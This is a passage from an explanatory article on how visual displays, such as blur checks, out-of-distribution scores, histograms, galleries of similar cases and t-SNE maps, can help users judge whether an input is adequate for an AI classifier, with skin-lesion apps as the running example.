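# Visual displays that help users judge whether their data are adequate for an AI system's decision

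## What makes data adequate, and how to tell whether a display helps

Many AI systems give advice about one case at a time, such as whether a mole looks malignant or whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan. The system computes its answer from the data it receives about that case, called the input, and it usually returns an answer even when the input cannot support one. An input display is any visual element that gives the end user (the person who acts on the answer) information about whether the input is adequate. Examples include a warning that a photograph is blurred, a mark beside a missing value, a row of similar past cases, and a gauge of how unusual the case is.

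A person can photograph a mole with a phone and send the picture to a skin-lesion classifier, a program that assigns diagnoses to pictures of skin. Such programs are easy to find. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested three of the most popular ones from the Google and Apple app stores, along with ChatGPT, on 102 images. A plain classifier always picks a diagnosis from a fixed list, even if the photograph is blurred or shows a carpet instead of a mole. The person sees the diagnosis, perhaps with a percentage, and must decide whether to see a doctor.

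### Four ways an input can fall short

The picture may be of poor quality. *Malignancy Prediction and Lesion Identification from Clinical Dermatological Images* (2021) lists awkward angles, bad lighting, the wrong distance and blur as the usual faults of phone photographs. These faults are common. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) started from 716 cases in SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case, and all three had marked the images as gradable in only 318. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review of nine studies, also found high rates of unevaluable images, even though clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures.

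Some classifiers use clinical information as well as a picture, and some of that information may be missing. *GAMF-Net* (2026) describes a classifier for phone photographs that come with up to 21 clinical variables about the patient and the lesion. People leave such fields blank, and age was missing from 31% of the 78 SCIN cases that Dolphin and Knowles studied most closely. If the software fills the blank with a typical value, users can't tell from the screen that the value is a guess rather than a fact about the patient.

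An input can also be sharp and complete but irrelevant to the question. A single photograph taken today cannot show whether the mole has grown since spring, however good it is, and neither can a well-lit photograph of the wrong mole.

Data can also be inadequate because they differ too much from the training data, the past cases from which developers built the model. Developers measure a model's accuracy on cases similar to the training data, so that accuracy may not hold for inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) cites studies in which performance dropped most for people whose skin colours were under-represented in the training data.

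*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the kinds of input change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a melanoma photographed under yellow kitchen light is still a melanoma. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x) does not. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is not on the model's list, so every answer the model can give is wrong. This happens when a rash is sent to a classifier that lists only tumours.

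A display that examines only a single input cannot reveal some changes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool built from data collected during a dengue outbreak. Once the outbreak is over, a patient with the same fever and headache is far less likely to have dengue. The probability of the diagnosis given the symptoms, P(y | x), has changed, so the tool may overdiagnose dengue even though the symptoms look entirely ordinary.

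The four kinds overlap. A blurred photograph is poor in quality and, if the developers used sharp ones, also distant from the training data. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A user can retake a blurred picture or look up a missing age, but another photograph will not help if the training data did not include the disease. Which kind causes the most errors also matters for design. Dolphin and Knowles cite a study by Rikhye and colleagues that compared patients' and clinicians' photographs and found that the mix of skin conditions, more than image quality, accounted for a model's errors on new data. A display that checked only for sharpness would miss the larger source of error.

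### Adequate for which model, and for which decision

No photograph is adequate in itself. A phone picture is the expected input for *GAMF-Net*. The same picture is foreign to a classifier whose developers used only dermoscopic images, which are magnified views taken very close to the skin or touching it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the dependence exact. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

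D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A network with a different architecture, or merely different internal weights, will probably have a different scope, even if it learned from the same data.

The effect of missing values also depends on the model. Dolphin and Knowles gave three general-purpose models the SCIN photographs alone, and then the photographs with the patient's age, body site, symptoms and other details. They counted how often a model's first diagnosis was on at least one of two dermatologists' lists. With the extra details, this rate rose from 43.2% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 55.1% to 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study had 78 cases, so these differences come from a handful of patients and may not replicate. If they do, marking age as missing would be a useful warning for users of one model but would mislead users of the other.

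Adequacy also depends on the decision. The system in *Malignancy Prediction and Lesion Identification from Clinical Dermatological Images* first locates lesions in a wide photograph, then estimates whether each is malignant. A picture taken at arm's length may be detailed enough to locate a lesion but too coarse to judge whether it is malignant. Higher-stakes decisions also need better data, so a mediocre photograph can justify booking an appointment but not cancelling one.

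### Why the model's confidence does not settle the matter

The percentage beside the diagnosis looks like the natural place to learn whether the picture was good enough. A typical classifier produces it by computing a score z for every diagnosis on its list and passing the scores through a formula called softmax, in which the share for diagnosis k is

exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

so that the shares add up to 100%. With two diagnoses, scores of 2 and 0 give the leading one 88%, and scores of 10 and 0 give it 99.995%. The formula compares the listed diagnoses with one another. It contains no term for how closely the picture resembles the training data.

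The percentage can therefore be high on an input unlike anything in the training data. In Li and colleagues' example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates the two. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that this is inherent in a widely used family of networks. Far from the training data, their scores change at a constant rate as an input moves further out in one direction, so the gap between two scores keeps widening and the percentage climbs towards 100. Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues report such overconfident predictions from skin-cancer systems in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers* (2020).

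Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with confidence scores of this type. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones also passed, on average. However, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out that softmax confidence does moderately well at flagging unfamiliar images, and better than its critics suggest. The score therefore carries some information about the input, but too little for a user to rely on.

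*Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation close to the phone example. It tested whether anything a model computes can identify which of several photographs of the same lesion or patient the model will classify correctly. Across nine models and six datasets, two images of the same case received different predictions about half the time. When a case had both correctly and incorrectly classified images, the model's confidence identified the correct ones only moderately better than chance, scoring between 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were ordinary clinical photographs, which the researchers say a detector of out-of-distribution inputs would not flag.

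Asking a chatbot how sure it is may be worse. The three models Dolphin and Knowles tested gave average confidence ratings of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 for their first diagnosis, and the ratings hardly varied from case to case. They correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18). All three were low- or mid-priced models, so stronger ones may do better.

### Unfamiliar inputs with correct answers

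Distance from the training data cannot replace confidence as the signal of a wrong answer, because a system can be right about unfamiliar data and wrong about familiar data. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures of a network that sorts small images into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The network classified 93.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness setting and 37.9% at four times. At the doubled setting, a warning that the picture is unlike the training data would arguably be true, but the network's answer would still be correct about four times in five. The network also misclassified about one unaltered picture in sixteen, and a warning about unfamiliar brightness would not have appeared for any of those.

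The system is certain to be wrong only under semantic shift, because the right answer is not among those it can give. In other cases, an input display gives users evidence about the system's advice, and they still have to weigh that evidence. Whether the display helps depends on what users do after seeing it.

### Reliance, and a test for displays

von Felten and colleagues adopt a definition of reliance as a "user's behavior that follows from the advice of the system". Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. A user who ignores the system altogether never overrelies, which is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) requires a user to avoid both errors at once.

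Agreement alone does not show reliance. If a user already thought a mole was harmless before an app agreed, the advice may have changed nothing. Researchers therefore often ask for a decision first, show the advice, and ask again. This procedure gives two ratios, both of which would be 1 for an ideal user. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

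The same logic applies to an input display, with adequate and inadequate inputs in place of right and wrong advice. Suppose that without a display, users follow the advice 80% of the time for both adequate and inadequate inputs. Display A lowers the rate to 60% for both. Display B keeps it at 80% for adequate inputs and lowers it to 50% for inadequate ones. Only display B helps users distinguish adequate inputs from inadequate ones. Display A makes them warier of the advice in general, including advice they had good reason to follow.

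We can estimate how much accuracy this loses by making some further assumptions. We assume that half the inputs are adequate, and that the advice is right on 90% of adequate inputs and 40% of inadequate ones. We also assume that users who set the advice aside are right 65% of the time on either kind of input, and that, within each kind, users are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice.

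| | Advice followed, adequate inputs | Advice followed, inadequate inputs | Difference | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 65% |
| Display A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 65% |
| Display B | 80% | 50% | 30 points | about 69% |

Display A has no net benefit, because users lose as much on adequate inputs as they gain on inadequate ones. Researchers who tested only inadequate inputs would see reliance fall from 80% to 60% and conclude that display A works. Measuring how often people follow the advice overall would not help either, because that rate falls under both displays.

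Display A would help if four in five inputs were inadequate. The system's advice would then be right only half the time, less often than users deciding on their own, so anything that discouraged users from following it would improve their decisions. Correct decisions would rise from 53% to 56% with display A and to 59% with display B. But a permanent notice to distrust the system, which doesn't examine the inputs, could help as much as display A.

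*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the two effects. It compares real users with a hypothetical user who follows the advice equally often but always knows when the AI is more likely than the human to be right. In the evenly mixed example, a user who followed the advice as often as people do with display A, but sorted the inputs perfectly by adequacy, would be right 75% of the time. The actual figure is 65%, ten points lower, because people sort the inputs imperfectly.

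Users who can perfectly tell adequate inputs from inadequate ones will still make mistakes if they follow all the advice on adequate inputs, because a tenth of that advice is wrong in this example. A careful experiment therefore reports how users responded to right advice and to wrong advice separately, for both adequate and inadequate inputs.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Asking people whether they trust a system or like a display is much easier than measuring how they act on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers have measured trust and reliance. From 729 search results, the review selected 22 experiments that assessed appropriate reliance by what participants did. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence, usefulness, satisfaction or preference.

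They object that trust ratings can be high when a user's judgement is poor, or low when it is good. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, even when they are wrong. Another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The two displays above suggest a more basic difficulty. Display B is distinguished by a difference between cases with good inputs and cases with bad ones, which a single rating at the end of a session cannot capture. Users of display B might report more or less trust than users of display A, and neither result would show whether they had told good inputs from bad.

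Satisfaction and preference ratings have the same defect, and they may favour the worse display. Raees and Papangelis note that explanations help users understand an AI system's advice but have often led them to rely on it too much. Their review can't show how often ratings and behaviour diverge, because they excluded studies that measured only trust. The argument against relying on ratings is therefore based on what ratings can express, not on how often they mislead.

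Behavioural measures need care too. Eight of the 22 studies report how often participants agreed with the AI, which mixes good reliance with bad. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight report underreliance. If a study measured overreliance alone, display A would look helpful because it made people wary. Definitions of overreliance also vary. One formula in the review counts only users who abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice, while a broader definition also includes those who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong along with the AI. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

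## What can be computed about an input, and what the number leaves out

A display can warn users about an input only after software has checked it. The simplest checks detect blur, noise or empty fields and don't require knowledge of the model. More elaborate checks compute an out-of-distribution score, which measures how far the input is from the training data. A detector compares this score with a threshold and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score is above it.

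### Blur, noise and missing fields

A sharp photograph contains abrupt changes in brightness, and blur smooths them out. A common blur check therefore compares every pixel with its four neighbours. If I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, the program computes

L(i, j) = I(i−1, j) + I(i+1, j) + I(i, j−1) + I(i, j+1) − 4 I(i, j)

and takes the variance of L over the whole picture. A low variance suggests blur. Along a single row of pixels, the same calculation adds the two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. An edge that jumps from brightness 10 to 200 then gives values of 190 and −190. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps, the largest values are only 38 and −38.

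This check for sharpness can be wrong. Smooth skin has fewer edges than carpet even in perfect focus, so a sharp picture of skin can be rated as blurry. The speckle in pictures taken in dim rooms also creates abrupt changes in brightness, so a noisy picture can be rated as sharp. Programs therefore estimate noise separately, for example from the standard deviation of brightness in a patch that should be uniform.

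For a form, the software can count the blanks. Let m_j be 1 if field j is blank and 0 if it is not, and let w_j be a weight for how much the field matters. The missing share is then

Σ_j w_j m_j / Σ_j w_j

If three of 21 equally weighted fields are blank, 14% of the input is missing. Good weights are hard to choose because the same details may help one model and hurt another, as the small study by Dolphin and Knowles suggests. The count also misses any blanks that an earlier program has filled with typical values.

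None of these checks flags a sharp, complete photograph of a disease that was absent from the training data. To flag one, the software has to compare the input with past cases.

### Distance to the nearest training cases

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because a small movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. Detectors usually compare features instead. A neural network turns a picture, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, and the list just before the diagnosis scores is the feature vector, written φ(x). The developer computes φ for every training case and stores the results. For a new input x, the software measures the distance to each stored case x_i,

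d_i = √( Σ_j (φ_j(x) − φ_j(x_i))² )

then sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest as the score.

With k = 1, one odd or mislabelled training case could make a strange input look familiar. A larger k requires several similar cases, which rare diseases may not have. If the training data contain eight pictures of a disease and k is 10, the tenth neighbour always shows something else, so even a typical picture of that disease may look unfamiliar.

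The method also needs the stored features. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that a practitioner who installs someone else's model may not have them.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance ignores how measurements vary together. Suppose a model uses the length and width of a mole, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two correlate at 0.8 in the training data, because long moles tend to be wide. A new mole at (1.5, 1.5) is long and wide, while another mark at (1.5, −1.5) is long and narrow, like a scratch.

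Each value is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of cases in a bell-shaped distribution lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The two marks are the same straight-line distance from the mean, √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. A program that checked each field separately would pass both marks. A program that checked straight-line distance would also pass both if its threshold passed the first.

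The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised measurements a and b with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

- For (1.5, 1.5), D² = (2.25 − 3.60 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5.
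- For (1.5, −1.5), D² = (2.25 + 3.60 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5.

If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of them have a D² below 5.99. With that value as the cutoff, the wide mole passes, since about 29% of training cases would lie further out, and the narrow mark fails, since only about one in 77,000 would be as extreme.

The two results differ by a factor of nine because the training data are spread out in one direction and tightly packed in another. The variance is 1.8 along the line on which length and width rise together, and 0.2 perpendicular to it. Both marks have a squared ordinary distance of 4.5, and dividing by the variance in each mark's direction gives 4.5 / 1.8 = 2.5 and 4.5 / 0.2 = 22.5. Lee and Kang describe this step as whitening, a rescaling that makes the variance equal in every direction, so that Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary distance.

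A classifier's features usually form several clusters, one for each diagnosis. The detector therefore computes D² from the input to the mean of each class and keeps the smallest value. The usual version assumes that all the clusters have the same oval shape, but real clusters may not.

### The energy score

A third method needs no stored training cases. It uses the scores z_k that the classifier computes for the diagnoses on its list, before softmax turns them into percentages:

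E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a setting that developers often leave at 1. Low energy counts as familiar.

The energy score reflects the overall size of a model's scores, which softmax discards. Suppose one picture gets scores of 10 and 8 for two diagnoses, and another gets 2 and 0. The gap is 2 in both cases, so softmax gives the leading diagnosis 88% both times. The energies differ, at −10.13 and −2.13, because the second picture matched neither diagnosis strongly.

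But energy depends entirely on the classifier's own scores. Some networks produce higher and higher scores as inputs get further from the training data, so a very strange input can have very low energy and be mistaken for a familiar one.

### An early test on health models

Developers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass. The detector therefore flags the other 5%, and its quality depends on how many unfamiliar inputs it also flags.

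Park, Awadalla and colleagues ran this test on models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021). They tried Mahalanobis distance, the energy score and a method based on Gram matrices, which measure how strongly pairs of features occur together. The Gram method stores the lowest and highest value for each pair in the training data, then adds up how far a new input falls outside those ranges. The last three columns below give the share of unfamiliar inputs that each method detected.

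| Unfamiliar data | Model's accuracy, familiar → unfamiliar | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions from another collection | 92.05% → 74.00% | 10.1% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Faces, given to the skin model | no correct answer | 100.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday objects and animals, given to the skin model | no correct answer | 99.8% | 95.1% | 5.1% |
| Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 78.50% → 2.10% | 45.6% | 41.8% | 7.3% |
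| Healthy people imitating Parkinson's movements | 82.01% → 26.67% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The skin model classified every face as a vascular lesion, and two of the detectors flagged nearly all the faces. The detectors did far worse on lesions from another collection, where the model had lost 18 points of accuracy. Mahalanobis distance flagged one in ten of those, only twice its rate on familiar pictures. This is a problem for an input display, because a person who has uploaded a picture of a frog can see the mistake without help, but few people could tell that a lesion photograph came from the wrong kind of source.

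Two of the accuracy figures need caution. Park and colleagues describe the other skin collection as an earlier version of the training collection with different labels, so some of its pictures may also have been in the training collection. The lung model's 2.10% is far below the 25% that random guessing among its four answers would give, so the new stethoscope recordings must have caused systematic errors. That figure should not be taken as typical of a change of device.

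### Inputs that differ only slightly

Newer benchmarks separate near inputs, which resemble the training data, from far ones, which clearly do not. Most report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, videos of surgery and brain scans. On the tissue slides, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 for far images but 0.63 for near ones, the nearest-neighbour method 0.90 and 0.62, and energy 0.84 and 0.57. Averaged over all three fields, energy scored 0.49 on near images, which is no better than chance.

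One detector did much better, averaging 0.96 on near images. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to colours and edges. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The detector separated tissue almost perfectly when it came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. Much of its success seems to come from recognising equipment, which matters less to a patient than an unfamiliar disease. The runner-up averaged 0.81 and missed nearly half of the near images when the threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar ones.

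When the model labelled an instrument in the surgical videos as a grasper, its average confidence was higher on videos of robotic surgery with other instruments (94%) than on familiar videos (79%). The human labels "near" and "far" also fitted these videos poorly, because the runner-up detector scored 0.81 on near images and only 0.55 on far ones. An input that looks very strange to a person may not be far from familiar data in the features a detector uses.

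Li and colleagues explain why inputs that resemble the training data are so hard to detect. They trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs. A more refined distance formula can't recover a difference that is missing from the features.

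Even when the features contain the difference, the detector has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions improved Mahalanobis detection by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input users will send.

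No single detector works best everywhere, either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) paired 21 detectors with 56 image classifiers that shared a design but were trained differently. The kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in results, and near inputs were the hardest to detect. The pairing of detector and classifier accounted for another 21%, more than the choice of either alone. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse. A company could therefore release a more accurate model and unknowingly make its warnings worse, unless it tested the detector again. The study covers only one main design, which is old, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

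In the same study, Krumpl and colleagues tested how well three scores could tell correct answers from wrong ones on familiar pictures. Softmax confidence scored 0.85, the nearest-neighbour method 0.63 and the Gram method 0.50. The Gram method was useless for finding mistakes on familiar pictures, even though it was one of the most consistent detectors of unfamiliar inputs. An input display built on it could complement the model's confidence but not replace it.

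### How far to believe the benchmarks

Some reported gains come from the way researchers test. Developers adjust the settings of many detectors using samples of unfamiliar data, then test the detectors on other samples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang compared that procedure with a stricter one that tests on a dataset not used for the adjustment. One detector, fitted to the features of classifiers for small everyday images, scored 0.945 under the usual procedure but 0.747 under the stricter one, below the 0.808 of a simple score with no settings to adjust. The fitted detector had largely learned to recognise one dataset. Choosing a single number on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation, so the finding isn't an objection to all tuning.

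Near inputs are also hard to collect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326 on a set of documents, well below chance. The paper attributes this score to a leak, in which the class of documents meant to be unfamiliar was already in the training data. A test for such leaks flagged one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and that pair was hard for other reasons. The risk of a leak therefore seems greatest when developers build their own near test by setting aside one class.

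A developer can avoid some of these problems by damaging familiar pictures on purpose. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, apply blur, noise, brightness changes and rotation in increasing amounts and check whether a detector's score changes steadily with the damage. This tests whether the score responds to a known fault, but not whether it responds to a new disease.

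### One number for several faults

Even a detector that reliably flags unfamiliar inputs may leave the user unsure what to do. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that existing detectors gave to several kinds of unfamiliar picture, including flipped photographs, handwritten digits and butterflies. The detectors separated each kind well from familiar pictures, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. Accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers used the scores to identify each picture's kind.

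The software would have to report the blur check, the missing fields and the distance separately, because the fix depends on the kind of fault.

### From a raw score to a number on the screen

A squared distance of 22.5 or an energy of −2.13 means nothing to most users, so designers convert it. Park and colleagues turned their raw scores into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, which they then showed to lay participants in a user study. Let s be the raw score, with higher values more familiar, t the threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and s_max the highest value. Inputs that pass get

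90 + 10 × (s − t) / (s_max − t)

so they all land between 90 and 100. Inputs that fail land between 0 and 90.

An 85 on this scale therefore marks an input that failed the test, although most people would read 85 out of 100 as a good result. A drop from 99 to 91 covers most of the variation among inputs that passed, but a further drop to 89 crosses the threshold. The score's name also makes it easier to misread. One screen in the study showed the result "malignant" beside a score of 99.7, which meant that the picture resembled the training data, but a user could easily take it for the probability of cancer.

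*ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), a system for displaying uncertainty, uses a scale with a more direct meaning. It measures the distance from an input to the centre of the closest class, then uses the distances of known training cases to estimate the share of familiar cases that lie closer. On this kind of scale, the wide mole in the earlier example would score 0.71 and the narrow one 0.99999. The cut-off of 5.99 corresponds to 0.95.

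On this scale 0.85 is unremarkable, because 15% of familiar cases lie even further out. An input with that score is acceptable here but would fail under Park and colleagues' conversion. The direction is also reversed, so a high number here means the input is unfamiliar. A user who moved between apps using the two scales could read both numbers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from one of them.

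ScatterUQ also lets users adjust the threshold with a slider. A more tolerant setting keeps more predictions, including more wrong ones, while a stricter setting rejects more good ones. Users can match the threshold to the stakes, but they need to understand this tradeoff. Neither scale gives the probability that an input is unfamiliar, which depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive.

### Why most flags can be wrong

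Suppose an app receives 1,000 photographs, of which 20 are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of familiar inputs it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

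πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The table compares this app with two others. The first has a detector that catches only 10% of unfamiliar photographs, roughly what Mahalanobis distance achieved on the other skin collection. The second receives ten times as many unfamiliar photographs as this app.

| Unfamiliar inputs per 1,000 | Share caught | Flags raised | Correct flags | Unfamiliar inputs among those not flagged |
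|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 67 | 18 (27%) | 2 of 933 (0.2%) |
| 20 | 10% | 51 | 2 (4%) | 18 of 949 (1.9%) |
| 200 | 90% | 220 | 180 (82%) | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |

A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful. In the first row, a flag raises the probability that a photograph is unfamiliar from 2% to 27%, which may well justify taking another one. The absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2%. In the second row, a photograph without a flag is almost as likely to be unfamiliar as it was before the check, so a green tick would give the user almost no reason to feel reassured.

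Developers can reduce false alarms by loosening the threshold, but with the same score this also leaves more unfamiliar photographs unflagged. If the first detector flagged only 1% of familiar photographs and still caught 90% of the unfamiliar ones, nearly two in three flags would be correct. Even then, the 18 correct flags may not all mark wrong answers, because a model can be right about unfamiliar data.

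Better drawing cannot remove these limits. Let U stand for whether an input is unfamiliar, S for its score, and g(S) for any gauge, colour or sentence that the software derives from the score alone. Information theory gives

I(U; g(S)) ≤ I(U; S)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No such display can be more informative than the score behind it, though a poor one can easily be less so. A designer can add other evidence, such as the photograph itself or similar past cases, and the user may notice something there that the score missed. But if a detector gives a familiar lesion and an unfamiliar one the same score, every gauge built on that score will show the same reading for both.

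## The displays that have been designed, and what each can hide

Designers have tried charts that show where a new case falls among past cases, galleries of similar cases, two-dimensional maps of the training data, gauges and icons, and marks on the input. Most of the working versions are for developers who check thousands of cases at once, not for a person checking a single case, such as a photograph of a mole.

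### A mark on a histogram

A histogram groups the training cases by one measurement and draws a bar showing how many cases are in each group. As an input display, it also has a line marking where the new case falls. A skin app might draw one chart for the patient's age, one for the length of the mole and one for its width. The user looks for lines beyond the end of the bars. If the bars for age stop at 80 and the patient is 97, the user can see that the case is unusual and that age is the reason. An age mistyped as 420 would be just as obvious.

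Charting each variable separately hides unusual combinations of values. For the long, narrow mark in the earlier example, both lines would fall among the bars, even though its combination of length and width is extremely rare. A scatter plot of length against width would reveal the problem, but 21 variables form 210 pairs, too many plots for a user to look through before deciding whether to see a doctor.

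A large set of histograms also produces false alarms. If the 21 variables were independent, about 66% of ordinary cases would have at least one value outside the middle 95% of its chart. Missing values cause the opposite problem when the software fills a blank with the average, because the line then lands in the middle of the chart, where it looks most reassuring.

Photographs have no list of measurements for users to read, so Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, built histograms out of the pictures themselves. When the user selects a new picture, the screen shows similar training pictures on the left and similar new pictures on the right, with each side sorted into five levels by an outlier score. If people with glasses appear only on the right, the training data probably contained few of them. For non-experts, the researchers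 called the two sides "original" and "new" and renamed the score a "suspicion score".

Sixty people, recruited through university mailing lists, used versions of this display to find out how a new collection of faces differed from the original one. Fifty-eight noticed hats, but only 33 noticed that more people were smiling, 26 noticed glasses, 15 facial hair and 9 neckties. People can therefore miss a difference even when the display puts the relevant pictures side by side.

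The method of choosing similar pictures also affected what participants noticed. With the same screen layout, 13 of 15 participants noticed the smiles when the software used features from a network trained to compare the original pictures with the new ones, but only 6 of 15 did when it used features from a general-purpose image network. Participants compared whole collections, so the experiment did not measure how well they could judge a single picture.

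### A gallery of similar cases

A gallery shows the input beside its nearest neighbours, which are the training cases with the most similar features, and usually gives their correct labels. The user compares them by eye, which can reveal problems that a score misses. In an earlier example, a distance score could barely detect dogs given to a network trained on cats. A gallery would show a dog next to a row of cats, and anyone could see the mismatch. Few people would notice that a rare skin disease didn't belong with a row of ordinary moles.

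*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) shows an input's neighbours in two galleries, one from the class the model predicted and one from other classes. In one example, a model classifies an oddly written 5 as a 0. The neighbours from the predicted class are zeros that look quite different from the input, while those from the other classes are fives that look like it. A person can see that the model was wrong and work out the right answer. In another example, the input resembles none of its neighbours, which suggests that it belongs to a class the model never learned. A gallery of only the predicted class would show a mismatch in both examples but would not help the user tell them apart.

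The main weakness of a gallery is that it always shows matches, even when none is close. If someone uploads a picture of a carpet to a skin classifier, the software will still find the ten moles most similar to it, and the row will look as complete as the row for a real mole. A user who can't judge the resemblance needs to know how similar the matches are to the uploaded picture.

A distance also needs a reference point. If the nearest neighbour is 8 units away, the user can't tell whether that is far until the display adds that 95% of training cases have a neighbour within 5 units. The display could place the neighbours along a line that starts at the input, with a shaded band from 0 to 5. A familiar input would have several pictures inside the band, while the carpet would have none, and the first mole would appear beyond it.

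Galleries show little about missing data. If the software filled in a patient's missing age before searching, it will find neighbours who match the filled-in age, and that match will look like evidence.

### A flat map of the training data

A projection draws every training case as a dot on a two-dimensional map and marks the new case among them. Ideally, similar cases lie close together, so users can interpret a case inside a cluster as familiar and an isolated case as unfamiliar. But a model may use hundreds of features, so the software has to distort some of the distances between cases to fit them on the map.

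t-SNE, a popular method for making such maps, sacrifices the ones that matter most here. It first converts the distances from each case i into shares of similarity:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between cases i and j, and σ_i is a width that t-SNE adjusts so that every case has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If 2σ_i² is 1 and a case has squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 to three others, its shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the case then moves 31.6 units away, at right angles to the plane that contains the other three, the squared distances become 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The shares stay the same because the extra 1,000 cancels out of the fraction, and softmax percentages have the same defect.

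t-SNE then looks for an arrangement of dots that reproduces these shares as well as possible. The other cases now give the distant one almost no share of their own similarity, but t-SNE averages the shares in both directions. The distant case therefore keeps its half of the attraction and ends up near some of the others. UMAP, another common method, measures each case's distances outwards from its nearest neighbour, so every case has at least one full-strength connection however remote it is.

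*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE always limits how far an outlier can appear from the rest of the data. The paper measures how far a point lies outside the rest of the data with a number α, which is 0 for a point within the outline of the others. In any map that t-SNE converges to, α cannot exceed about 3.6, even if the true value is far larger, and in practice it seldom exceeds 0.2. In one example, the outliers were fraudulent users, and t-SNE placed them in the ordinary clusters.

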